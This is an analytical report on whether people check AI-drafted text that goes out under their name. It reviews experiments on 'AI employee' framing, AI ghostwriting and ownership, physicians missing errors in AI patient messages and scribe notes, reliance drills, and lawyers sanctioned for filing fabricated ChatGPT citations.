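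The human employee group provides some support, because managers at these companies seem to have checked Alex's drafts at least as well as the ones they had supposedly made with a tool, so they weren't simply careless with subordinates' work. Wiles and colleagues also repeated their subgroup analysis with the human employee group as the baseline, and reported the same pattern. But changing the baseline only rearranges the same regression, so the key estimates are identical to three decimal places and don't confirm the result a second time.

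Even if the subgroup effect is real, putting an agent on the chart may not cause it. Companies chose whether to do so, and those that did were larger and had a higher share of middle managers among their participants (43%, against 30% elsewhere). The researchers checked company size but don't report a similar check for seniority. Managers at these companies may also have worked with agents that rarely made mistakes, which would give them a good reason to check less.

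### Asking someone else to look

The most reliable part of the subgroup result is the increase in requests for another review. In the newest version of their paper, Wiles and colleagues call this a "hot potato" effect. Wiles told Dunham that managers were "just kind of kicking it down the road."

Managers who asked for another review may have been making a sensible choice under the experiment's rules. A manager who asked gained three reward tickets if she had caught fewer than half of the errors and lost three if she had caught more than half. If she didn't ask, nothing changed. Asking was therefore the better choice whenever she thought she had probably missed most of the errors. Since the average manager at these companies caught well under half, it was often the right decision. The "AI employee" description also improved the match between these managers' requests and their performance,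 by an estimated 17 points.

Nobody carried out the second reviews, so the experiment can't show how many errors would have reached the final documents. A simple calculation gives some idea. Suppose a second reviewer catches a share *s* of the errors that the first one missed, and that managers who ask for help have missed as many errors as those who don't. The share of errors left at the end is then

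- AI tool: 0.63 × (1 − 0.50*s*)
- AI employee: 0.70 × (1 − 0.72*s*)

The two descriptions leave equally many errors in the documents when *s* is 37%. If second reviewers did better than that, the "AI employee" description would leave fewer errors, although it would take up more people's time. These managers caught about 37% of the errors on their own drafts, but the errors left after a first review are probably harder to find. In Skitka's flight simulator, adding a second person didn't significantly reduce errors.

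When another review was free in the experiment, 97% of the AI tool group wanted one. In many offices, asking a colleague to review a draft takes almost no effort. The extra requests for review might disappear there because nearly everyone would already be asking, while the weaker first check remained.

### Feeling responsible and being held responsible

Managers at companies with AI agents on their org charts assigned 27% of the responsibility to ALEX-3, although an employer can't penalize it by cutting its pay. Krass, in *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, describes a company where people ask why Kevin, its AI agent, made a mistake when something goes wrong. Another manager told Wiles and colleagues that nobody would give an AI a low performance review, but still put the blame "on the technology".

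Wiles and colleagues call this an "accountability wedge", a gap between who people feel is responsible and who can face consequences. If the travel money runs out in August, the finance director can't discipline ALEX-3, so he will send for the budget manager. She is as accountable as before, but she may have felt less accountable while reading the draft, when that feeling could have led her to check the figure.

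The experiment doesn't show that feeling less responsible caused the weaker checking. Managers divided the responsibility after they had finished reviewing, and the description could have separately affected their checking and their answers about responsibility. Some may have noticed that they had checked badly and blamed ALEX-3 to excuse themselves.

*Who's to Blame if AI Fails at Work?* (Bramwell, 2026) reports similar confusion in a Wharton study, where managers said it was unclear who should be held responsible when AI systems fail.

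Wiles recommends that a named person own every agent and answer for its mistakes. The finance director would then at least know whom to ask, but the experiment didn't test this recommendation. Reminding people of their responsibility did little in Kupfer and colleagues' hiring experiment or in Liu and Wu's trial with physicians.

### How the result was reported

Two articles about this experiment report subgroup results as if they applied to all participants. Rogelberg (2026), in *Adding AI ’employees’ is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats*, writes that people who thought an AI employee had produced the document found fewer errors. O'Donnell (2026), in *AI agents are not your “coworkers”*, reports 18% fewer errors found and a 44% increase in requests for further review. Across the whole sample, the difference in errors found was close to zero, and the difference in requests for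 further review was about two percentage points.

BCG, like some journalists, overgeneralized the result. The abstract in MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *IDE Lunch Seminar with Emma Wiles* (2026), from April, clearly limits the effect to companies with agents on their org charts. But BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees*, a summary of the team's *Harvard Business Review* article, and its *How AI “Employees” Reshape Workplace Behavior* (2026) both present the 18% as a finding about managers in general. The Star's *We’re only starting to grasp the pitfalls of using AI at work* (2026) reports the result correctly, giving the small overall difference before describing the subgroup, and Krass and Dunham also make the distinction.

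The reported fall in error catching varies slightly between versions. It is 16% in the March draft and, according to Dunham, in the 1 July version, subtitled *Evidence on Delegation and Oversight*. By late November, Wiles and colleagues had changed the subtitle to *Evidence on Delegation and Accountability* and the figure to 17%, while the other main results stayed the same. This difference is tiny compared with the uncertainty in the estimate, and matters much less than leaving out the subgroup.

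Rogelberg also reports that participants in the AI employee group worried more about losing their jobs and had less trust in how their company would use AI. In the March draft, both associations come from the survey, where companies had chosen how to talk about AI. Randomly assigning how the AI was described made no significant difference to worries about job security.

### What the experiment can tell us about signing

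All three groups had to review the documents and sign off on them, so the experiment didn't randomly vary whether people signed. Nobody sent a document under their own name, either. Wiles told Dunham that she would probably read an email drafted by ChatGPT before sending it, because "it has my name at the bottom". Her reason matches the accountability prediction, which the experiment assumed but didn't test.

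The subgroup result doesn't show that managers check better when they claim a draft as their own, because every group read something about who wrote the documents. The gap between the two groups could mean that the "AI tool" description made managers more careful, that the "AI employee" description made them less careful, or both.

Results from the human employee group suggest that managers caught fewer errors mainly because the draft was described as the work of an "AI employee". If claiming the draft were what made managers careful, they should have caught more errors in their own AI-assisted drafts than in those from Alex, the human employee. They didn't, either in the whole sample or at the companies with AI agents on their org charts. This isn't decisive, because these two descriptions also differ in whether a person or an AI wrote the text. Managers might check their own work more carefully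 but also check a human's work more carefully than an AI's, and the two effects could cancel out.

The experiment is therefore modest evidence that treating an AI as the author can weaken a manager's review at companies where AI agents have an official role. A company could reasonably respond by taking ALEX-3 off the org chart, but the experiment doesn't show whether the budget manager reads a draft more carefully when she presents it as her own.

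## Claiming authorship without feeling it: the AI ghostwriter experiments

The budget manager can put her name on an AI-drafted memo without feeling that she wrote it. Psychologists use the term "psychological ownership" for the feeling that something is yours, which people can have without a legal claim or byline. If this feeling makes people careful, she might check the memo less carefully than her own writing. But people can also be too lenient with their own work.

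The idea that people publicly claim AI text they don't regard as theirs comes from *The AI Ghostwriter Effect*. Draxler and colleagues ran its two studies in 2022 using the language model GPT-3.

### Postcards from New York

In the first study, 30 people imagined they were visiting New York and produced four postcards to a friend. They wrote one themselves, changed up to 30 words in an AI draft, picked one of three AI texts, and used one AI text unchanged. They uploaded all four to a blog-style website through a form with a blank author field.

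Participants also marked who each text should belong to, on a scale from −50 (me) to +50 (AI). They mostly assigned the AI-written postcards to the AI, and being able to edit or choose the text made no significant difference. But for each kind of AI postcard, only six or seven of the 30 participants named the AI as an author, and some of them also listed themselves. Even when they had no influence over the text, 23 left the AI out. Draxler and colleagues call this mismatch the AI ghostwriter effect.

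Half of the participants used a model trained on samples of their own writing, and the other half wrongly believed that theirs was personalised too. Real personalisation didn't measurably raise participants' sense of ownership. This is weak evidence because each group had only 15 people, and a tool that imitates its user more convincingly might have a bigger effect.

Seventeen of the 30 participants thought labelling AI-assisted texts shouldn't be mandatory. Some saw the AI as just a tool, and one feared a label would offend recipients. Another gave the usual defence of signing an AI draft, that leaving out the label was fine "as long as the person using the AI reviews the text".

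### A human ghostwriter called Sasha

In the second study, 96 new participants each received two postcards. They read that an AI had written one and a human ghostwriter called Sasha the other, although GPT-3 had written both. This time they chose authors from a menu that included the AI, Sasha and themselves.

Of the 96 participants, 71 (74%) named the AI and 79 (82%) named Sasha, the human writer. Participants felt slightly more ownership of the AI's text than of Sasha's. One compared AI to Word or Google Docs, which nobody credits, and another worried about hurting the human writer's feelings.

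Draxler and colleagues report that people credited the AI significantly less often than Sasha, but the published test result doesn't fit these counts. They say they used a statistic that divides the squared difference between the counts, here 64, by the number of people who credited only one of the two ghostwriters. That number must be at least 8, so the statistic can't exceed 8, yet the published value is 31.92. The gap may still be real, but it is less certain than it looks.

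The difference between the two studies is much larger. Fewer than a quarter of participants named the AI when given a blank field, compared with about three quarters of those given a menu. Seeing "AI" on the list probably reminded people that they could name it. But ChatGPT also came out between the two studies, and the second one drew more attention to the ghostwriters. An office email is closer to the blank field, because the program fills in the sender's name and has no obvious place to list anyone else.

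Even when people chose from a menu, their feelings about authorship only weakly predicted what they declared. The correlation between attributing the text to the AI and naming it as an author was 0.24.

Neither study measured checking. The postcards described trips that nobody had taken, so participants had no real facts to verify.

### Making an AI text feel like one's own

Researchers have since mostly studied what makes AI-assisted text feel more like the user's own. *Where Do I 'Add the Egg'?* (2025) summarises several studies in which people felt more ownership the more they wrote, and also when the software showed which parts came from the AI. *AnchoredAI* (2025) cites work in which people who edited AI suggestions, or used only some of them, felt more in control and more accountable.

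Joshi and Vogel (2024), in *Writing with AI Lowers Psychological Ownership, but Longer Prompts Can Help*, tested whether longer instructions to the AI would have a similar effect. They had 31 people each produce four short stories of 150 to 200 words, three with AI and one without. Participants then rated their sense of ownership, their responsibility for the story, and their personal and emotional connection to it, and the researchers averaged these ratings.

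| What the participant wrote | Average ownership (1 to 7) |
|---|---|
| A 3-word prompt | 1.80 |
| A prompt of 50 to 100 words | 3.90 |
| A prompt of 150 to 200 words | 4.57 |
| The whole story | 6.29 |

Participants spent an average of 8.4 minutes on the longest prompts, nearly as long as the 9.5 minutes they spent writing the story themselves, but still felt much less ownership. In a second experiment with 34 people, requiring even longer prompts didn't raise ownership any further.

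In *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership*, Joshi and Vogel (2025) then made short prompts tiresome to submit. Anyone who wrote fewer than 150 words had to hold down a button for up to a minute or, in another version, move a slider up and down as many as 225 times. The median ownership rating among the 29 participants was 28 out of 100 with an ordinary button, 41 with the hold-down button and 48 with the slider.

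People wrote longer prompts to avoid the chore, but their ownership ratings were more closely related to mental demand than to prompt length. One participant who used the slider felt "a slightly deeper connection since I sort of had to work for it". Everyone used the ordinary button first, so practice may explain some of the increase in ownership. But if part of the feeling of ownership comes from effort alone, people can feel it more strongly without knowing the text any better.

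The ratings include responsibility, so these results could matter for the accountability prediction. In Mosier and Skitka's simulations, pilots who felt accountable double-checked the automation more often. But Joshi and Vogel didn't test whether people who felt more ownership read the AI's stories more carefully.

### Does ownership make people check more or less?

One argument is that people monitor a text less closely if it doesn't feel like theirs. Yukita, Miller and Mackenzie (2025) offer a plausible reason in *Human-AI Writing as Distributed Cognition*. People normally revise while they write. A manager typing "travel spending will stay flat" might stop halfway because she remembers that fares have gone up. If an AI writes the sentence, she loses that chance to catch the mistake and must rely on reviewing the draft afterward.

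In their review, Yukita and colleagues cite an experiment in which students who wrote essays with ChatGPT struggled to quote from them afterwards. The researchers warned that this might weaken error-monitoring, but this was not a measured result. Remembering less of a text doesn't always mean checking it less. Yukita and colleagues also report that when people moved from paper to word processors in the 1980s, they remembered less of their own text but reread it more.

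The form of the AI's help may also matter. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (Welzel and Vincent, 2026) studied 47 people who wrote about a short story. Those who saw a finished AI answer stayed closer to the AI's text than those who saw only an outline. But the finished answer and the outline were for different tasks. Neither contained mistakes, so the study can't show whether people would have caught any.

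The main evidence on the other side comes from an experiment without AI. In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2015) asked people to choose answers to five logic problems and explain each choice. Participants then saw every problem again, with an answer and argument supposedly from another person, and could change their minds.

On one problem, the researchers secretly presented each participant's own answer and argument as somebody else's, and a different answer as the participant's own. About half of the participants later said they had noticed the swap, and the researchers left them out of the main analysis. Most of the others rejected the argument they had written a few minutes earlier.

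| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 237 | 174 |
| Said they noticed the swap | 53% | 46% |
| Rejected their own argument | 56% | 58% |
| Rejected it when their answer was wrong | 66% | 69% |
| Rejected it when their answer was right | 41% | 43% |

The last three rows cover only people who hadn't noticed. They rejected bad arguments more often than good ones, so they weren't simply being contrary. Earlier in the second experiment, the same people had answered this problem quickly and then had to justify their answers. At that stage they changed 20% of their wrong answers and 24% of their right ones, so they showed no ability to tell the two apart.

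The share of correct answers also rose, from 41% to 62% in the first experiment, but the swap itself could account for most of that rise because it gave a correct answer to everyone who had been wrong. If people had blindly kept whatever answer carried their label, about 59% would have been correct.

If the budget manager comes to see the AI's memo as her own, she may read it as leniently as these people read their own arguments. Longer prompts could even make her worse at checking the memo, at least the points she put into the prompt herself.

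### How far the swap applies to AI drafts

The swap changed the supposed author, but it also gave participants an opposing answer to defend. Trouche and colleagues say that people examine an argument most thoroughly when they disagree with its conclusion. When people agree with it, they tend to examine it superficially, whoever wrote it. The budget manager usually has no other travel figure in mind when she opens the draft, so she may skim it whether or not it feels like hers.

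Leaving out half of the participants is another weakness. Discover's *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* points out that those who noticed the swap tended to be better at the problems, so the rest may just not have been paying much attention. But inattention alone wouldn't easily explain why the rest rejected more bad arguments than good ones. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* argues that many participants in such experiments detect the swap even if they don't report it. If so, some of those who stayed in the analysis may have recognised their own argument.

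A later set of experiments used numbers instead of arguments. In *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information* (2018), Trouche, Johansson and colleagues had 299 people estimate life expectancy in eight countries and then revise their estimates after seeing someone else's. For one or two countries, the "other person's" estimate was the participant's own, and the number labelled as the participant's was false.

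Among people who didn't report noticing, the average final answer moved only 22% to 39% of the way from the false number to their real estimate. Giving the two numbers equal weight would have moved it 50%. So a label was enough to make people favour a number they had never given for that country.

In all of these experiments, the label affected people because they believed it. The budget manager knows she didn't write the memo, even if she signs it. If she regards it as the AI's work, as most of the postcard participants did, she may not be as lenient with it as people are with their own arguments, and could read it as critically as a colleague's draft.

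In Wiles and colleagues' experiment, managers caught about as many errors in drafts they had supposedly made with an AI tool as in drafts by a human subordinate. This is weak evidence that they weren't more lenient with their own work.

### Researchers editing abstracts

How people treat an AI draft may depend more on how good it looks than on whose it feels like. For *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, Hazra, Lee and colleagues recruited 300 people with a background in computer science to edit three research abstracts each, and analysed results from 297. Participants saw extracts from each paper alongside either its published abstract or one written by GPT-4o. The researchers told some participants whether a person or an AI had written the abstract, and told the rest nothing about its source.

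Each participant earned $15, and another $15 if one of their abstracts, chosen at random, convinced at least two of three reviewers. This gave them a financial reason to improve the text, although the reviewers never saw their names. This table shows the average number of characters participants inserted, deleted or replaced.

| Abstract | Source not disclosed | Source disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 310 | 248 |
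| AI-written | 245 | 211 |

When participants didn't know the source, they changed about a fifth less in the AI-written abstracts than in the human-written ones. When they were told the source, they edited both kinds less, but the drop was statistically significant only for the human-written abstracts. Hazra and colleagues suggest that people became more deferential when they knew a person had written the text.

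However, the two drops differ by about 28 characters. By a rough calculation, the 95% confidence interval for that difference is about −50 to 105 characters, so the experiment doesn't show that disclosure affected one kind of abstract more than the other. Hazra and colleagues also write in their conclusion that participants edited AI-written abstracts more once they knew the source, but their averages show slightly less editing.

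Participants rated the AI-written abstracts 73 out of 100 for readability, compared with 68 for the human-written ones. People who rated an abstract as more readable also tended to change it less, so readability could explain much of the gap in editing. But the researchers tested this kind of explanation only for confidence, and found that readability accounted for nearly half of the extra confidence participants had when they worked on AI-written abstracts.

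Lighter editing may also have been the right choice. When participants didn't know the source, reviewers accepted 73% of the edited human-written abstracts and 71% of the AI-written ones. The researchers hadn't planted any errors and had checked the extracts the AI worked from, so there may have been little to fix.

### Feelings and checking

None of these experiments counted the errors people missed in an AI draft. The abstract study comes closest to measuring how carefully people checked. The researchers randomly assigned the source, so something about the AI's writing led people to edit it less, and readability is a reasonable guess.

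Psychological ownership is less clearly linked to checking. Researchers have shown that they can increase it, but not that doing so changes how carefully people check AI text. Trouche and colleagues changed how critically people judged an argument by changing whose argument they thought it was, but this also gave people an opposing answer to defend.

We know even less about declared authorship. Draxler and colleagues recorded whom people named as the author, but they didn't randomly assign anyone to claim a text, so we can't tell whether signing an AI draft changes how people feel about it, let alone how carefully they check it.

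If disagreement makes people read critically, the budget manager could write down the travel figure she expects before she opens the draft. A wrong figure would then contradict her own answer. These studies didn't test this method, and the method would fail if she just remembered last year's figure, because the tool copied that figure.

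## Doctors who send AI-drafted messages and notes under their own names

Some doctors now sign AI drafts every working day, and mistakes in those drafts can do more damage than a wrong travel figure. Most US health systems let patients write to their doctors through an online portal, and more than 100 of them use AI to help write replies. The record system drafts an answer to each message. The doctor can edit the draft, send it unchanged or write her own reply, and whatever she sends goes out under her name.

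AI scribes do something similar for visit notes. The software records the appointment, converts the speech to text and condenses it into a draft note (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026, *For the record*). The doctor reviews and approves the draft, which then enters the patient's record.

A doctor's review of an AI-drafted message matters legally as well as medically, because California doesn't require an AI notice on messages that a licensed clinician has read and reviewed.

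### Four flawed drafts out of 18

In a simulation described in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (2025), Joshua Biro and colleagues had 20 primary care physicians from 13 sites around Baltimore and Washington answer 18 patient messages, each with an AI draft they could edit before "sending". Four drafts contained errors. One misspelled the name of a medicine, one gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, one overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and one treated a child's diabetic emergency as a stomach bug.

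Physicians missed two thirds of the flawed drafts on average, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. At least 13 of the 20 physicians missed each of the four errors, and 19 sent at least one message with an error in it. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports that between 35% and 45% sent the flawed drafts unedited.

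Some physicians edited a draft without correcting its error. If at least 65% of physicians missed the error in a draft and at most 45% left that draft unchanged, at least 20% edited it but left the error in.

The sick child had textbook signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin lets acids build up in the blood. It can be fatal without hospital treatment. The AI draft gave generic advice about stomach viruses, which can also cause vomiting and stomach pain. A correct edit would have replaced that advice with an instruction to take the child to an emergency department immediately. Ideally, the physician would also have phoned, because the parents might not see a portal message for hours. Only five of the 20 physicians flagged the problem.

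Afterwards, 18 physicians said they trusted the AI's performance and 15 said the drafts were safe to use. All but one physician in the study had just sent a message containing an error, including at least 14 of the 15 who said the drafts were safe.

With so few physicians, the results are imprecise. If 13 of 20 miss an error, the true rate could be anywhere from about 41% to 85%. The patients were also fictitious, so the physicians had no prior knowledge of them to draw on and less reason to worry about the consequences.

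The study had no group that wrote replies without AI, and some physicians might have mistaken ketoacidosis for a stomach virus even without it. It also had no group that checked the drafts without sending them as their own. The study shows that physicians can miss serious errors in messages they send, but not whether sending the messages as their own made the physicians more or less careful.

In the simulation, 22% of the drafts contained errors. Biro and colleagues suggest that physicians became less vigilant because most drafts were fine. If real drafts contain errors less often, physicians may be even less vigilant when checking them.

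### What clinicians do with real drafts

Clinicians at a New York health system seem more sceptical of AI drafts, judging by its logs. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) followed 75 health professionals there from October 2023 to August 2024 and found that they used only 19.4% of the drafts. Usage rose from 12% to 20% after the health system refined its instructions to the AI.

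Other places have reported similar rates. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) lists two live trials in which clinicians used 12% and 20% of drafts. In a third, they used 17.5% of drafts and sent 2.6% of all drafts with little or no editing, which is roughly one in seven of those they used.

Doctors can also reject a draft without checking it. A doctor who prefers to write her own replies may never read the AI's version. The New York system drafted answers even to the 80% of messages that got no reply from anyone.

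The time clinicians spent is slightly better evidence. NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings* reports that clinicians who started with a draft took a median of 331 seconds to respond, compared with 355 seconds for those who started from scratch. If the clinicians who used drafts had just pressed "send", they would probably have saved more than 24 seconds. However, those times may include reading the patient's message and looking things up, and clinicians may have used drafts for different kinds of questions than the ones they answered from scratch.

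In another study that Hu and colleagues summarise, physicians with access to AI drafts spent more time reading and no less time replying. In examples from that study, physicians kept the AI's pleasantries but made substantive changes to the rest.

Usage may be low partly because drafts need so much editing. *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026) compared AI drafts with clinicians' own replies to the same messages, using another AI model to match the content. It estimated that the best drafts would reduce a clinician's edits by 25% to 26%. The best commercial model's drafts covered 43% of the content of the clinicians' replies, but only 20% of the drafts' own content matched anything in those replies.

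Much of the mismatch probably comes from differences in judgement and style rather than AI mistakes. When Seegmiller and colleagues treated one clinician's reply as a draft for another, the estimated reduction was only 24%.

The paper says the hospital network didn't allow the researchers' models to answer live messages, but Dartmouth's press release, *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, gives the impression that doctors were editing live drafts. The release describes a woman with constant nausea, for whom the AI suggested a change in diet, and says a physician "replaced" this by asking whether she might be pregnant. The physician had probably written the question independently, and the researchers compared the two texts later.

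Tim Burdick, a family doctor who worked on the study, guesses that AI drafts will help substantially only when doctors have to edit less than 30% of the content. When a draft needs more work than that, a doctor in a hurry can save time by discarding it, which shows up in the logs as low usage, or by sending text she wouldn't have written herself, which is much harder to detect.

### Who corrected the dictated notes?

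O'Kane and colleagues give a much more encouraging figure for human review, writing that it reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. The numbers come from *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018), which examined 217 notes that 144 physicians dictated in 2016. But a professional transcriptionist corrected each note before the physician reviewed and signed it.

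| Version of the note | Notes with a clinically significant error | Total number of these errors |
|---|---|---|
| Software's text | 138 (63.6%) | 468 |
| After the transcriptionist's corrections | 32 (14.7%) | 41 |
| After the physician signed | 17 (7.8%) | 21 |

The transcriptionists, who didn't sign the notes, eliminated 91% of the errors. The physicians then eliminated about half of the 41 that remained.

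This comparison is unfair to the physicians, because the transcriptionists went first and could fix the obvious mistakes. In one note, the software had turned "follow up in 3 to 5 d" into "neck veins are evaluated". The physicians halved the remaining errors, which is evidence that many of them read what they sign. But most of the improvement came from the transcriptionists, whose job was to correct the text. A hospital that asks only its doctors to review AI drafts shouldn't expect the same result.

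Some physicians evidently didn't read the notes closely. When transcriptionists can't make out a word, they leave a blank between question marks for the physician to fill in. Sixteen of the signed notes (7.4%) still had these marks, and in three cases the missing word was clinically significant.

### Errors in AI scribes' notes

The physicians in Zhou and colleagues' study had composed the notes themselves. A doctor using an AI scribe has more to check, because the scribe also selects what to include.

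Thirty-one physicians at the University of California, Davis used an AI scribe to draft 7,545 notes over two months in 2024. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports the physicians' ratings of 356 of those drafts. About two thirds raised no concerns, but 5.3% contained an error that could cause serious harm if nobody corrected it. If the rated drafts were typical, about 400 of the 7,545 had an error that serious. Taylor and colleagues didn't measure how many of these errors remained in the signed notes.

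Physicians left 14.9% of the 960 notes with editing data completely unchanged. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, clinicians reported that 21.1% of 494 notes needed no editing. Leaving a note unchanged could be reasonable if most drafts have nothing wrong with them.

The differences between physicians at Davis are more worrying. On average, one changed 1.9% of the words and another changed 69.3%. They may have had different specialties, patients and writing preferences, but it would be worth checking whether the physicians who edited least also missed the most errors.

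When clinicians do edit, they mostly change the medical content. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 200 edited notes by 73 clinicians at another Californian hospital. Tests, procedures and orders featured in 40% of the edits and medication in 27%, while only 7% concerned tone or how certain the note sounded. In one example, a clinician changed "one pump" of the epilepsy drug Keppra to 500 mg. The researchers sampled only edited notes, so they couldn't measure how often clinicians sign without reading.

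In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey that included 141 British GPs who use AI scribes, 41% said they correct nearly all of the documentation, and 16% said they correct a tenth of it or less.

### What the draft leaves out

Physicians reported missing information, the most common problem, in 18% of the Davis drafts and invented information in 11.5%. Some of the researchers from the patient message study found a similar pattern in *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology* (Biro, Handley and colleagues, 2025), in which medical residents acted out 11 real appointments with two AI scribes. Errors appeared in 31 of the 44 drafts, and 88 of the 127 errors were omissions.

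If a draft wrongly says that a patient has diabetes, the doctor can recognise the error when she reads it. To catch a draft that leaves out the patient's weight loss, she has to remember that the patient mentioned it and notice that it's missing. As Biro and colleagues point out, this is harder if she has seen several other patients before she reviews the note.

Absurd mistakes are much easier to spot than omissions that leave a sensible sentence behind. In *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, Dutch cardiologists describe a scribe that turned the stomach medicine pantoprazole into *plantenzorg*, or "plant care". In Zhou and colleagues' study, one physician dictated oxycodone every four hours as needed for pain. The software dropped "as needed", and neither the transcriptionist nor the physician put it back, so the signed note recorded the opioid as a regular dose.

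This explanation is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. Between the transcriptionists' version and the signed notes, errors involving missing words fell by 24%, slightly less than the 32% fall in all other errors, and errors involving added words fell by only 18%. In the patient message study, most physicians also missed the misspelled medicine and the outdated vaccine advice, which were both visible in the text.

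The Davis figure of 18% is probably too low, because physicians were rating notes from their own appointments. If a physician had forgotten that a patient mentioned weight loss, she wouldn't have reported it as missing.

An AI-drafted reply to a patient may leave out a question the doctor would have asked. Seegmiller and colleagues found that clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies, whereas small AI models without special instructions did so in 2% of their drafts. Those models were also much more likely than clinicians to offer an assessment or a treatment plan. A doctor who finds a confidently worded plan sensible may never ask the question that would have changed it.

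The patient's message is at least still on the screen, so the doctor could read it and decide what her answer needs to include before she looks at the draft. This is similar to the idea that a budget manager should write down the travel figure she expects, and it is also untested here.

### Testing doctors with deliberate errors

A hospital could test whether its doctors read AI drafts by secretly putting errors into a few of the drafts. Hunter, Moulange and colleagues call this a reliance drill in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024), and compare it to the fake scam emails companies send to see which employees fall for them.

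In their example, doctors use AI to answer patients' emails. In about one in a thousand emails, the system prompts the AI to include a small but medically important mistake. Doctors pass if they catch it and fail if they try to send the email, in which case the hospital tells them about the mistake immediately. If many doctors fail, they may need training, or the hospital may need to change how it uses AI.

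Unlike a signature, a drill guarantees that someone will find out if a doctor misses the error, because the hospital already knows where the error is.

The danger is that a patient receives the false advice. Hunter and colleagues suggest blocking outgoing emails during a drill, scheduling drills away from emergencies and letting doctors suspend them when a message is urgent. Afterwards, someone has to check that the drill caused no harm. Zhou and colleagues point out that other staff can view a visit note before the physician signs it, so the hospital would also have to hide the altered version from them.

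Drills could also harm doctors' work. Staff who think their employer might trick them at any moment may become anxious or switch to AI tools that the hospital doesn't monitor. Others may overreact and start rejecting good drafts. Hunter and colleagues therefore recommend debriefing doctors after each drill to explain that they should neither trust the AI blindly nor ignore it.

There seems to be no direct evidence that reliance drills work. Hunter and colleagues didn't run any, but they outline a trial with at least 150 medical students. One group would answer multiple-choice questions alone, a second would answer them with AI advice, and a third would get the same advice plus one or two drills with feedback.

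Indirect evidence gives some reason for optimism. Learning about errors helped participants in Skitka's flight simulator, and immediate feedback may have helped those in Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiment. But Shaw and Nave gave feedback on every answer, which is very different from an occasional drill.

One drill per thousand messages may be too few. The New York study covered about 55,000 messages in ten months, so there would have been 55 drills. If clinicians used 19.4% of those drafts, only about 11 drills would have tested anyone in the group of 75. The health system could slowly build up an estimate for its staff as a whole, but most individuals would never face a drill. Even if they did, you couldn't conclude much from a single failure, because a doctor who catches 90% of errors will still fail one drill in ten.

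More frequent drills would give better estimates, but they would take more time and use up more goodwill. A hospital could get some of the same information more safely by running drills in a training session, though doctors who know they are being tested will probably read more carefully than usual.

The study should also have some doctors answer the same messages without a draft. Hunter and colleagues define a doctor as relying too much on AI only if she would have done better on her own. A doctor who would have missed the ketoacidosis anyway needs different training from one who missed it because she read in the draft that it was a stomach virus.

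## Court filings and police reports: certified documents with AI errors

A doctor's name under a message only implies that she checked it. By law, lawyers who file papers in US federal courts certify that they have looked into what the papers say. Police officers who use the most widely discussed AI tool for drafting reports must also sign a statement that they reviewed the text. AI errors have turned up in both court filings and police reports.

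### What a lawyer's signature certifies

The lawyers' duty comes from Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. Richmond (2025) quotes its main parts in *Rule 11 Signature Requirement*. At least one lawyer must sign every pleading, written motion and other paper in her own name, and people without a lawyer must sign for themselves. The court must strike an unsigned paper unless someone promptly fixes the omission.

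A lawyer who signs or files a court paper, or later relies on it in argument, certifies that its legal arguments rest on existing law or a serious case for changing it, that its factual claims have evidence behind them or are likely to after further investigation, and that she isn't filing it just to harass someone or cause delay. She certifies this to the best of her knowledge, after an inquiry that was reasonable in the circumstances.

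How much checking is reasonable depends partly on circumstances such as how much time the lawyer had. But the standard is objective, so sincerely believing that a case exists is no defence if a competent lawyer would have looked it up. In a 1991 Supreme Court decision, Justice O'Connor applied the same standard to clients who sign court papers themselves.

The court can penalise any lawyer, firm or party responsible for a violation, including someone who drafted the filing but didn't sign it. A firm normally shares responsibility for what its lawyers do. The penalty can be no larger than is needed to deter a repeat.

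### Signing a colleague's AI research

The first well-known AI case under this rule was Mata v. Avianca, in which Roberto Mata sued the airline over a knee injury on a flight. His lawyer, Steven Schwartz, couldn't practise in the federal court where the case ended up, so Peter LoDuca, another lawyer at his firm, signed the filings while Schwartz kept doing the legal work.

In March 2023 LoDuca signed, under penalty of perjury, a document that Schwartz had researched with ChatGPT. Several of the court decisions it cited didn't exist. Judge Kevin Castel's *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023) quotes LoDuca's testimony that he "was basically looking for a flow" when he checked the document, and for large grammatical errors. He didn't open any of the cases or ask Schwartz about his research, because he trusted Schwartz, a colleague of more than 25 years.

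Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers listed seven decisions they couldn't find. LoDuca forwarded their reply to Schwartz without reading it. The court then ordered LoDuca to produce the cases. Schwartz wrote an affidavit for him, attached excerpts from the fake decisions and took it to LoDuca's office, twenty feet away. According to Schwartz, LoDuca "looked it over, and he signed it." By then Schwartz had searched for one of the cases and failed to find it.

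LoDuca signed a second time without checking, although the other side had told the court exactly what was wrong and a judge was waiting for an answer. This resembles the defensiveness that Tetlock found in people who had already taken a position. It also isn't unusual. Sterne Kessler's *AI Hallucinations in Court Filings and Orders* describes a New York lawyer who had cited seven fake cases and responded with an 88-page appendix that the court called incoherent.

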